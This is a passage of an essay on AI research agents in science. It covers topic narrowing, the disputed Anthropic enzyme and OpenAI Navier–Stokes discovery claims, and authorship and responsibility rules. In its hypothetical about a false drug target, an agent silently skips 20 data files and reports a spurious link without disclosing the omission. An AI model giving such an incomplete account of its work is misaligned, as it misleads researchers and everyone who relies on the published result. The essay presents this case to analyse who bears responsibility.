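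Outsiders have reason to be careful with such figures. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from people. The new index may avoid some of these problems by using work records, but Anthropic still chose the records and applied the scale. In July, METR (2026) also warned that it is hard to compare AI's contribution with human effort and that companies are more likely to report successes. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which could let them check the index.

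The news site gentic.news reports that another Anthropic test compared the next steps its researchers chose with those its models suggested. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a second-hand account of a company's own test, and choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a worthwhile project. But if the trend is real, researchers will have good reason to follow an agent's advice more often.

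### Influence without authority

Scientists can make the final decision and still let an agent determine most of their options. A microbiologist who receives 200 ranked hypotheses from Co-Scientist will probably read the top 20 carefully and ignore the rest. The ranking has eliminated 180 hypotheses, even though she made the final decision.

An AI agent's suggestion can lead to a new line of research. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how researchers used Robin, FutureHouse's agent, to look for treatments for an eye disease. After an early experiment, Robin recommended measuring which genes were active in the treated cells. The researchers found increased activity in ABCA1, a gene that helps move fats out of cells, and later found the same increase with another drug Robin had suggested. Nobody had asked Robin to decide whether ABCA1 deserved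 attention, but its advice led people to study the gene. Advice like this is a good reason to use such an agent, and also to keep track of where ideas come from.

AI can also influence what scientists study by making some questions much easier to answer than others. AlphaFold2 succeeded partly because protein folding had plenty of data and a clear way to score predictions. Bisht and colleagues worry that scientists will increasingly choose problems with these features, even if other problems matter more. They compare this to the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant.

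Their example is the search for better solid materials for batteries. Such a material must conduct ions well, remain stable where it meets the other parts, and be practical to manufacture and recycle. If a researcher can easily score conductivity on a computer, an AI system can search for materials that conduct well, and it will find them faster than anyone can work out whether a factory could make them. The researcher may then spend years on conductivity when manufacturing is the real obstacle.

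Easy questions can still be a good choice. A scientist with limited money should care about her chance of success, and solving an easier problem can make a harder one solvable. The danger is that she chooses a problem because her tool can handle it, without comparing it with the alternatives.

### Do different models suggest different ideas?

Training can also push an agent's suggestions towards ideas that scientists already like. After a language model has learned from a lot of text, companies usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. Bisht and colleagues argue that this favours familiar ideas, because the people who rate the answers have read much the same literature as everyone else. That helps a student who wants a summary of a field, but it is less useful to a scientist looking for an idea the field has overlooked.

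To test how varied the suggestions are, they gave 12 models from four companies 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology. Each model wrote ten new hypotheses to extend each paper. They then turned every hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score.

| Field | Similarity of repeated answers from one model | Similarity of answers from different companies' models | Distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | Distinct ideas in one answer from each of ten models |
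|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.72 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Biology | 0.76 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The numbers of distinct ideas are estimates from a formula that gives less weight to hypotheses that resemble each other. A scientist who asks ten different models for one hypothesis each gets the equivalent of three or four distinct ideas, only slightly more than if she had asked one model ten times.

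Some similarity is unavoidable because all the hypotheses extend the same paper, and human experts might agree with each other too. The experiment also doesn't show that training on people's preferences caused the similarity, and Bisht and colleagues claim only that the results are consistent with that explanation. The models could resemble each other because they learned from many of the same texts. Whatever the cause, a scientist who wants a second opinion on what to study may do better to ask a person with a different background than to ask another model.

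### Has AI narrowed the range of topics?

In the largest study of AI's effect on the choice of topics, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers. According to Bisht and colleagues' summary of the results, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics studied by scientists collectively, and with 22% less engagement between scientists.

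Scientists can become more successful individually while their field narrows. Imagine 100 microbiologists who each study a different question. A new AI tool works well for ten of these questions because they have large datasets, so 40 of the scientists abandon their own questions and move to those ten. Each of them now publishes more, and their papers get more citations because more people work on the same subjects. But up to 40 questions now have no one studying them.

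The study is observational. Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had chosen to use AI with those who hadn't, rather than assigning it at random. Scientists who use AI may already have had more money, larger teams or more ambition, in which case they would have published more anyway. A scientist who starts using AI therefore shouldn't expect to triple her output. AI may not have caused the narrowing either. Some fields may have concentrated on a few topics first and adopted AI later because those topics had produced so much data.

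Researchers could get better evidence by following the same scientists before and after they adopt AI and comparing them with similar scientists who don't. An experiment that gave randomly chosen laboratories early access to an agent would be better still, although their choice of topics might take years to change.

We also can't learn much about today's agents from these results, because most of the papers must have appeared before the agents existed. Narrow prediction systems need large datasets, but Co-Scientist can suggest hypotheses in a field that has very little data, so agents might widen the range of topics. But if they mostly suggest popular ideas, as Bisht and colleagues' experiment indicates, they could reduce it further. A 4.63% reduction is small, but a trend in that direction would matter if most scientists came to rely on the same few models.

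### The specification problem

People who want to keep control of the questions have to state them precisely, which is hard because, as Kohli warned, an agent may break an assumption that nobody wrote down. The microbiologist who might have got a disinfectant could add that the chemical must be safe for patients, but the agent might then suggest a drug that costs too much to make or breaks down before it reaches the infection. A human colleague would know these answers were useless because she would understand why the microbiologist wanted the drug.

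Longer instructions help, but nobody can write down every assumption in advance. Bisht and colleagues add that the right goal often changes during a project. Suppose a battery material performs much worse in the laboratory than in a simulation. An agent whose goal is to find materials for which the simulation and the experiment agree may discard this one as a failure. A researcher might realise that the simulation has left something out and decide that finding it is now the most important question.

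The specification problem weakens the laboratories' assurance that people will set the goals. Whoever fills the gaps in a vague goal also chooses part of the question. If the microbiologist asks an agent to "find out why some bacteria survive gentamicin", she sets the goal but leaves the agent most of the choices that define the research, including which bacteria to study, what counts as an explanation and when to stop.

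She could avoid this by giving the agent a narrow task, as King's group does with its yeast system. This keeps the system from pursuing unrelated questions, but also from proposing any explanation that doesn't fit its fixed form of hypothesis, however good the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent a broader question and review its choices at fixed points, before it has spent most of the budget. This keeps people involved in decisions they could not have anticipated, although it takes more of their time.

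### What if an agent ranks a whole field's hypotheses?

Public funders could face these problems on a much larger scale. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that the Genesis Mission, a US government programme, has put robotic laboratories and autonomous experiments at the centre of federal science strategy. If agents can generate thousands of hypotheses for these laboratories, someone has to decide which deserve money and equipment, and would be tempted to let another agent rank them.

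Suppose a funder receives 2,000 proposals on antibiotic resistance and can pay for 100. An agent could read all 2,000 in a day, apply the same criteria to each and notice links to research that a small committee might not know. Human committees also have serious weaknesses. Bisht and colleagues point out that scientists already have incentives to choose safe, incremental projects, so a good ranking system might select some unusual ideas that a committee would reject.

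But a mistake in one widely used ranking could affect the whole field. If one committee member dislikes a certain theory, its supporters can apply to another funder, but they may have no other funder to try if all of them use the same model, or different models that favor the same proposals. Scientists would also learn what the model ranks highly and write their proposals to match. Some would use agents to write them, and those agents might have the same blind spots as the model.

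Bisht and colleagues suggest training AI to recognise important questions by showing it public reviews of papers and research proposals. This could teach a model how experts weigh the importance of a problem against the chance of solving it. But the reviews would also reflect the experts' shared prejudices, so the method could reinforce the preference for familiar ideas that Bisht and colleagues criticise. Their proposed public register of AI-generated hypotheses seems more promising, because a funder could use it to see which ideas agents keep repeating and which subjects they neglect.

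A funder that could predict perfectly which projects will succeed would still have to judge how much each success would be worth. A project with a 10% chance of producing a new antibiotic may be worth more than one with a 90% chance of slightly improving a battery, depending on how much the public values each. A funder could use an agent to estimate the chances and let people decide what the results would be worth. It could also reserve some of its money for proposals that the agent ranked poorly but a human expert was willing to defend. If those projects did as well as the top-ranked ones, the funder would know that the ranking wasn't working.

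## When a company says its AI made a discovery, what did the AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had made a discovery in biology, and OpenAI announced one in mathematics. In both cases people decided where to look and agents did most of the searching. Other researchers who had been working on the same thing soon came forward. Calling a result a discovery suggests that it is new, true and important, and that whoever found it didn't get it from somebody else. An agent's result can be useful without meeting all of those conditions.

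### The biology behind Anthropic's claim

Cells normally copy their DNA into RNA, a similar molecule that carries genetic instructions. Enzymes called reverse transcriptases do the opposite, copying RNA into DNA. Some bacteria use these enzymes to detect invading viruses, and some viruses use them against other viruses.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found some reverse transcriptases whose genes sit in an unusual place, next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic named these enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. They occur mainly in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

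The repeats matter because CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a row of repeats too. Bacteria copy the CRISPR row into short RNAs, which guide a cutting protein to matching stretches of DNA. Scientists can aim the protein at a different gene by giving it a different RNA. ARTs might also become a tool if they work in a similar way, but nobody knows yet what they do.

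### Who did what in the search for enzymes

Anthropic's scientists chose to look for reverse transcriptases, gave Claude five examples, and asked it to search public DNA databases for interesting new ones. About 950 agents then worked for 21 hours, using software they had written themselves. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed the repeats, counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

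The agents also found data from a 2022 experiment on a microbe infected with jumbo phages, which are unusually large. They reported that the infected microbe had made a lot of RNA from the repeats. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* points out that Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments showed that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs.

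The agents therefore did more than AlphaFold2 does, since they decided which of 200,000 enzymes deserved attention and suggested why. But the evidence is weaker than some of the publicity suggests, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Amodei wrote on X that the "molecular machine" might be "a new gene editing mechanism". Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who found the results very interesting but said that "they don't demonstrate gene editing". Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own press release.

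In *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review describes three steps towards this kind of breakthrough: finding a strange sequence, working out what the enzyme does, and getting it to do something useful. Anthropic has taken only the first. O'Donnell cites a widely shared post in which a biologist argues that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The history of CRISPR supports this argument. Biologists puzzled over its repeats long before anyone could use it to edit a gene, and the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the inventors of the editing tool.

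### The group that already knew

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, Mestre came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He says the group identified the repeats and the partner protein more than a year ago and had analysed the same 2022 experiment that Claude's agents later found.

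His group had not published this work but had shared much of it with Claude. Mestre used Claude to write code and draft text, and gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. He also doubts that agents could have found the enzymes so quickly without help, because the enzymes are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell apart from random sequences.

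Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists could not see them. Mestre accepts that "coincidences happen", and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. In 2023, ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre had advised, filed a patent on reverse transcriptases that included his. If that filing is public, Claude could have learned about the enzymes from it, though not necessarily about the repeats. Claude could also have found the system independently, since 950 agents can look at far more sequences in a day than a small group can.

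However, Anthropic's reply doesn't fully answer Mestre. Anthropic says that nobody had *published* the system, but his point is that people in the field knew about it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed this: "We've been talking with him about these for years." Outsiders also have only the company's word about the training data, and Anthropic's report didn't give the exact prompts. Researchers could settle the matter by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his results. If that model also singled out the repeats, his conversations with Claude weren't necessary for the discovery.

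If Mestre is right that the two systems are the same, Anthropic's result is less original, but it is more likely to be correct because two groups have seen the same repeats next to the same enzymes.

### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody could prove whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blow-up. A real fluid can't reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid correctly. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

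On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a blow-up can happen. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inward, stretching and speeding up without limit, while its energy stays finite. The official problem allows an outside force, but the proof doesn't settle what happens without one.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how much the company's staff steered the agents. On 1 September, the staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems and set agents to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups of agents to prove that a blow-up is impossible and others to prove that it can happen. They also added some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which ignore a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours.

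This convinced the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other problems to it, gave them the Euler solution and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and passed these on to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. The company said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

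OpenAI says the later prompts drew on the agents' own results, so its staff may not have contributed any mathematical ideas. But they chose the problem, noticed which partial success to build on and decided where to spend the money, much as the head of a laboratory would.

GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust GPT-6 Astra, but people do have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they wanted. If the Lean version left out the requirement that the outside force be smooth, for example, Lean would accept a proof of a much easier theorem.

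NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned little from it because it is so hard to read. The Greek site Enikos.gr, relaying a BBC report, says the body that runs the prize agrees that the problem appears to be solved but needs time to assess the solution. The proof has much stronger confirmation than Anthropic has for its enzymes. "It is a huge deal to know the answer," Dallas Albritton of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

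### Buckmaster's question

The rumour OpenAI had heard was about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster at New York University and Levent Alpöge at Anthropic. They had proved that a fluid can blow up under the Euler equations if an outside force acts on it, and they were working towards Navier–Stokes. They had used language models too. Scientific American reports that they had checked their proof in Lean and were trying to rewrite the models' barely readable explanation so that other mathematicians could follow it.

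The two kept drafts of their work in OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had heard of their progress and that its team had then concentrated on outside forces, a part of the problem that mathematicians often ignore. He asked whether his drafts could have influenced OpenAI's system. According to the BBC report, he stressed that he was not accusing anyone, though some later articles describe his remarks as an accusation of theft.

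OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and said nobody had accessed any particular user's data to solve the problem. It said that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, might have helped to make its models better, though it thought this unlikely. It later said nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system. It also acknowledged that the pair had been first to solve the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force.

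The evidence that OpenAI copied the proof is weak. Its agents solved the Euler problem *without* an outside force, which is a different result, and OpenAI says the two proofs differ significantly. But the effort wasn't completely independent, because by OpenAI's own account it began with the rumour. Learning that somebody has solved a famous problem makes it much easier to justify spending millions of dollars on it, because you know it can be solved. If the rumour also mentioned outside forces, as Buckmaster's account suggests, OpenAI would have known where to look.

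Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Mestre has decided he can't and is winding down his projects with Claude. If many scientists did the same, the companies would lose some of the people best able to judge their agents' results.

### The 722 manuscripts

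On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant enough. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how hard some problems are for computers, and claimed partial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem, about the distribution of prime numbers.

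About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematics manuscripts have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's overview *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that those without a formal proof may contain errors.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that ruined its central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Scientific American credited outside experts with finding the error in the withdrawn papers. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is not an estimate of the error rate because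 hardly anyone could have read the rest in a day.

Experts have since checked small parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

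When Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, the model called it a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. This is poor evidence against the result, since a weaker model may reject a proof that it can't check. But it shows that asking a chatbot can't replace a formal proof or an expert.

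Mathematicians have so far checked only part of the claim that OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems, and at the end of November Infobae still described the results as possible advances. Many of them may well be correct, and Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard University, thinks the release began "a new era" for mathematics.

### Four tests for a discovery

These disputes suggest four questions to ask when a company announces a discovery by AI.

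The first question is whether the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers Bloom had missed. A result can also be new only in a trivial sense. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, examined a random sample of the materials that Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted and found that many were small variations on known ones. DeepMind replied that small changes to a material can have important uses.

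Companies should also say whether the system could have got the answer from people's unpublished work, which is a separate question from who deserves credit. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, so Mestre's unpublished research doesn't automatically give him priority. But Anthropic also said that its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own", and that would be false if Claude had learned the answer from him. A company could support such a claim by publishing its prompts and logs, and by letting an outsider search the training data for a rival's drafts.

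How a discovery is confirmed depends on the field. A Lean proof can establish a theorem almost completely, but a claim about an enzyme needs experiments, preferably in a laboratory with no stake in the result. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that independent mathematicians still need to judge the assumptions and significance of even formally checked results.

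The last test, whether the system recognised why its result mattered, is the most debatable. If an agent prints a million sequences and a biologist spots a remarkable one, the biologist seems to have made the discovery. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman reject the view that AI systems can't make discoveries because discoverers need special mental abilities, such as awareness of their own reasoning. They propose an account of discovery that doesn't require such abilities. On either view, knowing who noticed a result's importance helps to predict what the system could do without people.

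| Test | ARTs | Navier–Stokes proof | The 722 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it new? | New in print, apart from the enzyme itself, but some experts already knew of it | Yes | Experts have to check each result |
| Is it independent of unpublished work? | Anthropic says so, but no outsider has checked | A rumour about other people's work prompted the effort; OpenAI denies seeing the work | Hard to judge, because OpenAI didn't publish the prompts |
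| Has anyone confirmed it? | Only that the repeats produce short RNAs | Lean accepts the proof, and mathematicians believe it | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| Who saw why it mattered? | An agent noticed the likeness to CRISPR | Mathematicians, decades ago | OpenAI selected the results, though the model may have chosen some questions |

The last cell reflects a suspicion among mathematicians that the model posed some of the problems itself. Several told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more of the research than OpenAI has claimed, including choosing some of the questions.

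### Is narrowing a search enough?

A system that fails some of these tests can still make a real contribution. O'Donnell accepts that narrowing a search is valuable in itself, though he wants companies to be clearer about what counts as a discovery. Claude's agents narrowed 200,000 enzymes to 20, a task that Anthropic says could take an experienced scientist weeks or months. A laboratory that can study only a few enzymes a year depends on choosing the right ones, and a biologist who had never heard of Mestre's work would have welcomed the list. GPT-5's search for solutions to Erdős problems was useful in the same way because it found some that a specialist had overlooked.

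The value of a shortlist depends on both what the agents chose and what they rejected. Anthropic announced one interesting system out of 20, but nobody knows how many equally interesting ones were among the thousands of candidates the agents rejected. The company could find out by asking experienced biologists to choose 20 candidates from the same database, mixing the two lists, and having a laboratory test them without knowing who picked each candidate. Similarly, Sutherland says OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve. Mathematicians could then compare the model's successes and failures to work out which kinds of problem are worth giving it.

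## Who is responsible for a conclusion that an AI system reached?

The disputes over Anthropic's enzymes and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof were mostly about credit, the recognition for producing a result. Responsibility is the duty to explain a result, correct it and take the blame for careless mistakes. The people who sign a paper normally get the credit and take on the responsibility. An AI research agent can do most of the work but can't take responsibility for any of it, so using one can separate the two.

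Under the current rules, the people who publish a result are responsible for all of it, however much of the work an agent did. This rule is sensible, but it works well only if those people can find out what the agent did.

### How a false result could reach print

Suppose the microbiologist gives an agent data on 60 strains of bacteria, of which 30 survive gentamicin and 30 die. She asks it to find a protein that a new drug could block. One protein is mutated in 15 of the strains that survive and 15 of those that die, so the mutation has no link to survival.

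However, 20 of the strains come from a hospital that uses a different file format. The agent's code can't read these files, so it skips them, and the agent doesn't mention this in its report. By chance, the missing strains are ten survivors without the mutation and ten non-survivors with it. Among the other 40, the mutation appears in 15 of 20 survivors but only 5 of 20 non-survivors. The agent reports a strong link, the microbiologist publishes it, and a drug company spends two years trying to block the wrong protein.

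No person chose to leave out the data, and the paper gives no sign that anything is missing.

### Why journals reject AI authors

In the winter of 2022–2023, some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author on their papers, and journals had to decide whether to allow it. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the range of early opinion. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed substantially. Thorp argued that it couldn't, and that researchers shouldn't use AI to prepare manuscripts at all. Most journals decided that researchers may use AI if they disclose it but may not name it as an author.

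The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, says that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper and, because it isn't a legal entity, can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright (COPE, 2023). COPE holds the human authors "fully responsible" for the whole manuscript, including any part that an AI produced. The American Mathematical Society has adopted the same position (*Use of Artificial Intelligence*), so it also applies in mathematics, where AI has produced some of its most impressive results.

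The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has the best-known definition of an author. As Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, summarises it, an author must do all of the following:

1. Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work.
2. Draft the paper or review its intellectual content.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and make sure that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

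An agent may well contribute substantially to the research and write the whole draft, but it can't be accountable for the work, which is ICMJE's fourth condition for authorship. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* excludes chatbots from authorship for this reason and adds that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct. COPE has also made the rule easier to enforce. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE now recommends retracting papers if there are serious concerns about who is accountable for the research, or if the authors hid AI involvement.

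Another rule is more relevant to the missing strains. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added that all authors "should have the ability to review the data supporting study results". The microbiologist would have met this requirement without opening any of the 60 files, because they were on her computer.

### Papers that test the rules

In February 2026 four physicists and an OpenAI manager released *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose main formula AI had found. The paper is about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate how likely a collision is to produce particular particles. They had often presumed that one type of gluon amplitude was always zero, but the paper shows that it is nonzero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

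The general expression for this amplitude quickly becomes complicated as gluons are added, with 32 terms for six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a much simpler formula that works for any number of gluons in one special case, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the proof took the model 12 hours and the physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

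The last name listed on the paper is "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI". Weil is the manager who made the mistaken claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems. The wording makes him a representative of the company, not the model, and doesn't make clear whether he signed for his own work or for that of OpenAI's staff and software. But responsibility is not a serious problem here, because the physicists understood the question, confirmed the formula by a separate method, and can explain it.

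The only listed author of OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem is "OpenAI", according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the bloggers that the whole company had achieved the result, and that they shouldn't single out the few people who had prompted the model and checked the proof.

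The blog compares this with the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line but also lists nearly three thousand people at the end. The blog suggests that OpenAI should also list people if it publishes in a journal, and name at least one person to handle the legal matters that COPE mentions. A reader who finds an error would then know whom to ask.

The blog also argues that once a company releases a model, the model becomes a tool, and an outsider who solves a problem with it doesn't need to list the company as an author. This seems right, but oddly, if the same model produced the same proof from the same prompt, the author would be OpenAI before the release and the outside user afterwards. Credit would depend on who had access to the model, even though the model's contribution hadn't changed.

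In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) tested what happens when an AI appears as an author. They invented a scholar called Rachel So and used language models to write more than ten papers in her name. Journals and preprint servers don't allow AI authors, so the team put the papers on an ordinary website, where Google Scholar found them. Each paper stated that Rachel So was an "AI scientist". Within months, a bachelor's thesis had cited one of the papers, and the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* had invited Rachel So to review a paper, apparently without realising that she didn't exist. The team declined.

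This case shows that a disclosure inside a paper may not reach people who see only the author's name. It involved one invented scholar with very few citations, so it doesn't show that researchers value AI-written papers. Monperrus and colleagues want publishers to accept AI authorship, but they agree that AI systems can't suffer professional consequences or correct their errors as a human author must. They suggest distinguishing those who can contribute intellectually from those who can bear responsibility.

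### The Leiden Declaration and its critics

Mathematicians disagree about whether an AI system should ever be listed as an author. The Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, a statement of principles, affirms "the humanity of authorship". Some mathematicians refused to sign it because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes be its author.

Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a newsletter post that defends the Declaration, acknowledges that the definition of an author doesn't logically exclude AI. It calls the Declaration's position a political statement. One reader commented that decisions about authorship reflect how people want to organise society, including whom they hold accountable for what AI produces.

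OpenAI took the opposite position when it presented *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a collection of results by its AI. It said it respected the Declaration's signatories, but argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. According to OpenAI, its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, and "we take responsibility for their correctness", but the mathematical arguments came from the system. One of the people who wrote the Declaration called this "very clever and extremely political", because it lets OpenAI "take all responsibility and no credit".

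OpenAI is right that a person shouldn't take credit for a proof she didn't find. But OpenAI also benefits from crediting its AI, because the credit advertises a product it sells. The people who checked the proof could be honest without listing the AI as an author, by signing the paper themselves and stating on the first page that a model had found the argument.

Existing authorship rules make it difficult to name someone responsible. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher in computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human being, make a substantial intellectual contribution and take full responsibility for the work. OpenAI's system fails the first and third conditions. A mathematician who only checked the proof might fail the second, which would leave the paper with no eligible author.

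Another reader of the newsletter suggested that ACM should allow an AI as a co-author as long as a human author takes responsibility for everything. This would record the AI's contribution, but people who see an AI's name beside a human's may assume that the two share the responsibility. A short statement of who did what would give them the same information without that risk.

### The responsibility gap

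The person named as responsible for a paper may not deserve the blame for an AI agent's mistake. Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". The people who make and operate such machines can't fully predict what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame these people for the results, but the machines can't take the blame either.

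In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) distinguish causal from moral responsibility to explain why an agent can't take the blame. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, the child has caused the damage but is too young to deserve moral blame, though a parent who failed to pay attention may deserve it. In their view, someone is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, are capable of moral choice and had a relevant duty. They argue that current AI agents don't understand moral duties and have no inner motivation to follow them.

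Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be moral agents, and they don't rule out that future systems could be. A simpler reason not to hold an agent responsible is that it has no career or reputation to lose, as Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*. Banning the microbiologist's agent from a journal for three years wouldn't make it more careful. This argument doesn't depend on whether an agent could be conscious or understand morality.

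The table applies the conditions for blame to the false drug target.

| Who or what | Control over the error | Knowledge of the risk | Could deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiologist | Could have counted the strains in the analysis | Should have known that agents make mistakes with data | Yes |
| Agent | Could have reported the skipped files | Had the error messages from its code | No |
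| Developer | Could have made the agent report every skipped file | Depends on its tests and earlier complaints | Yes |
| University | Could have required a check before publication | Depends on its experience with agents | Yes |

The responsibility gap is small in this case. The microbiologist didn't know about the 20 missing strains, but she could have known that agents sometimes mishandle data, and simply counting the strains would have revealed the problem. The gap would be larger if an agent had made thousands of choices over several weeks, including a mistake that a competent scientist would probably have missed. She would then have had little control, even though her name was on the paper.

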